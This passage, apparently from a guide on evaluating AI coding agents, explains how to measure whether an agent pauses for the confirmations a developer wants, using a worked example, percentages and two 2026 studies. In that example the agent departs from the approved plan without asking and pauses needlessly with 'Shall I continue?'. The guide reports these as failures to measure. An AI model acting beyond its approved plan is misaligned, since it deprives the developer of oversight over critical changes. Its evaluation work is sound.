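| Wrote "Shall I continue?" with half the work done | Question in prose | None | Answered "yes" after 20 seconds |

The agent paused five times, two of them (40%) for reasons the developer wanted it to stop for. The developer would have wanted a pause on three occasions, and the agent stopped on two of them (67%). The developer responded to the pause about the payment settings in two seconds, so they probably didn't examine the change.

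An analyst should report both percentages, because one can change without the other. If a new rule let the tests run without approval, the number of pauses would fall from five to three, and the share of pauses with a preferred trigger would rise from 40% to 67%. But the agent would still not have paused for the departure from the plan, so its coverage of the preferred triggers would remain 67%.

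Software can tag some triggers automatically. If the log includes commands and file paths, a rule can mark any action that affects production systems or security settings. Time and token counts can show when a task has exceeded its budget. A person or a language model has to identify ambiguous instructions and departures from the approved plan by comparing the transcript with that plan and the original request. The tag should depend on what the agent was about to do, not on how the user reacted, because a quick approval doesn't make a production change less critical.

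Two studies of users' interaction preferences offer rules for borderline cases. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) separates questions about missing facts, such as a budget or recipient, from requests for permission to act. It also requires a request for approval to name a specific action, so "Shall I continue?" has no preferred trigger in the example. *PrefIx* (2026) requires the agent to register each request for confirmation through a tool call, which makes requests easy to count but leaves out questions asked only in prose.

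Cases where the agent should have paused but didn't take the most work to find. An automated search of every tool call can find production changes that ran without approval, but reviewers still have to read a random sample of turns to find ambiguous instructions that the agent resolved by guessing. They should judge those turns by the triggers the user chose before the session began.
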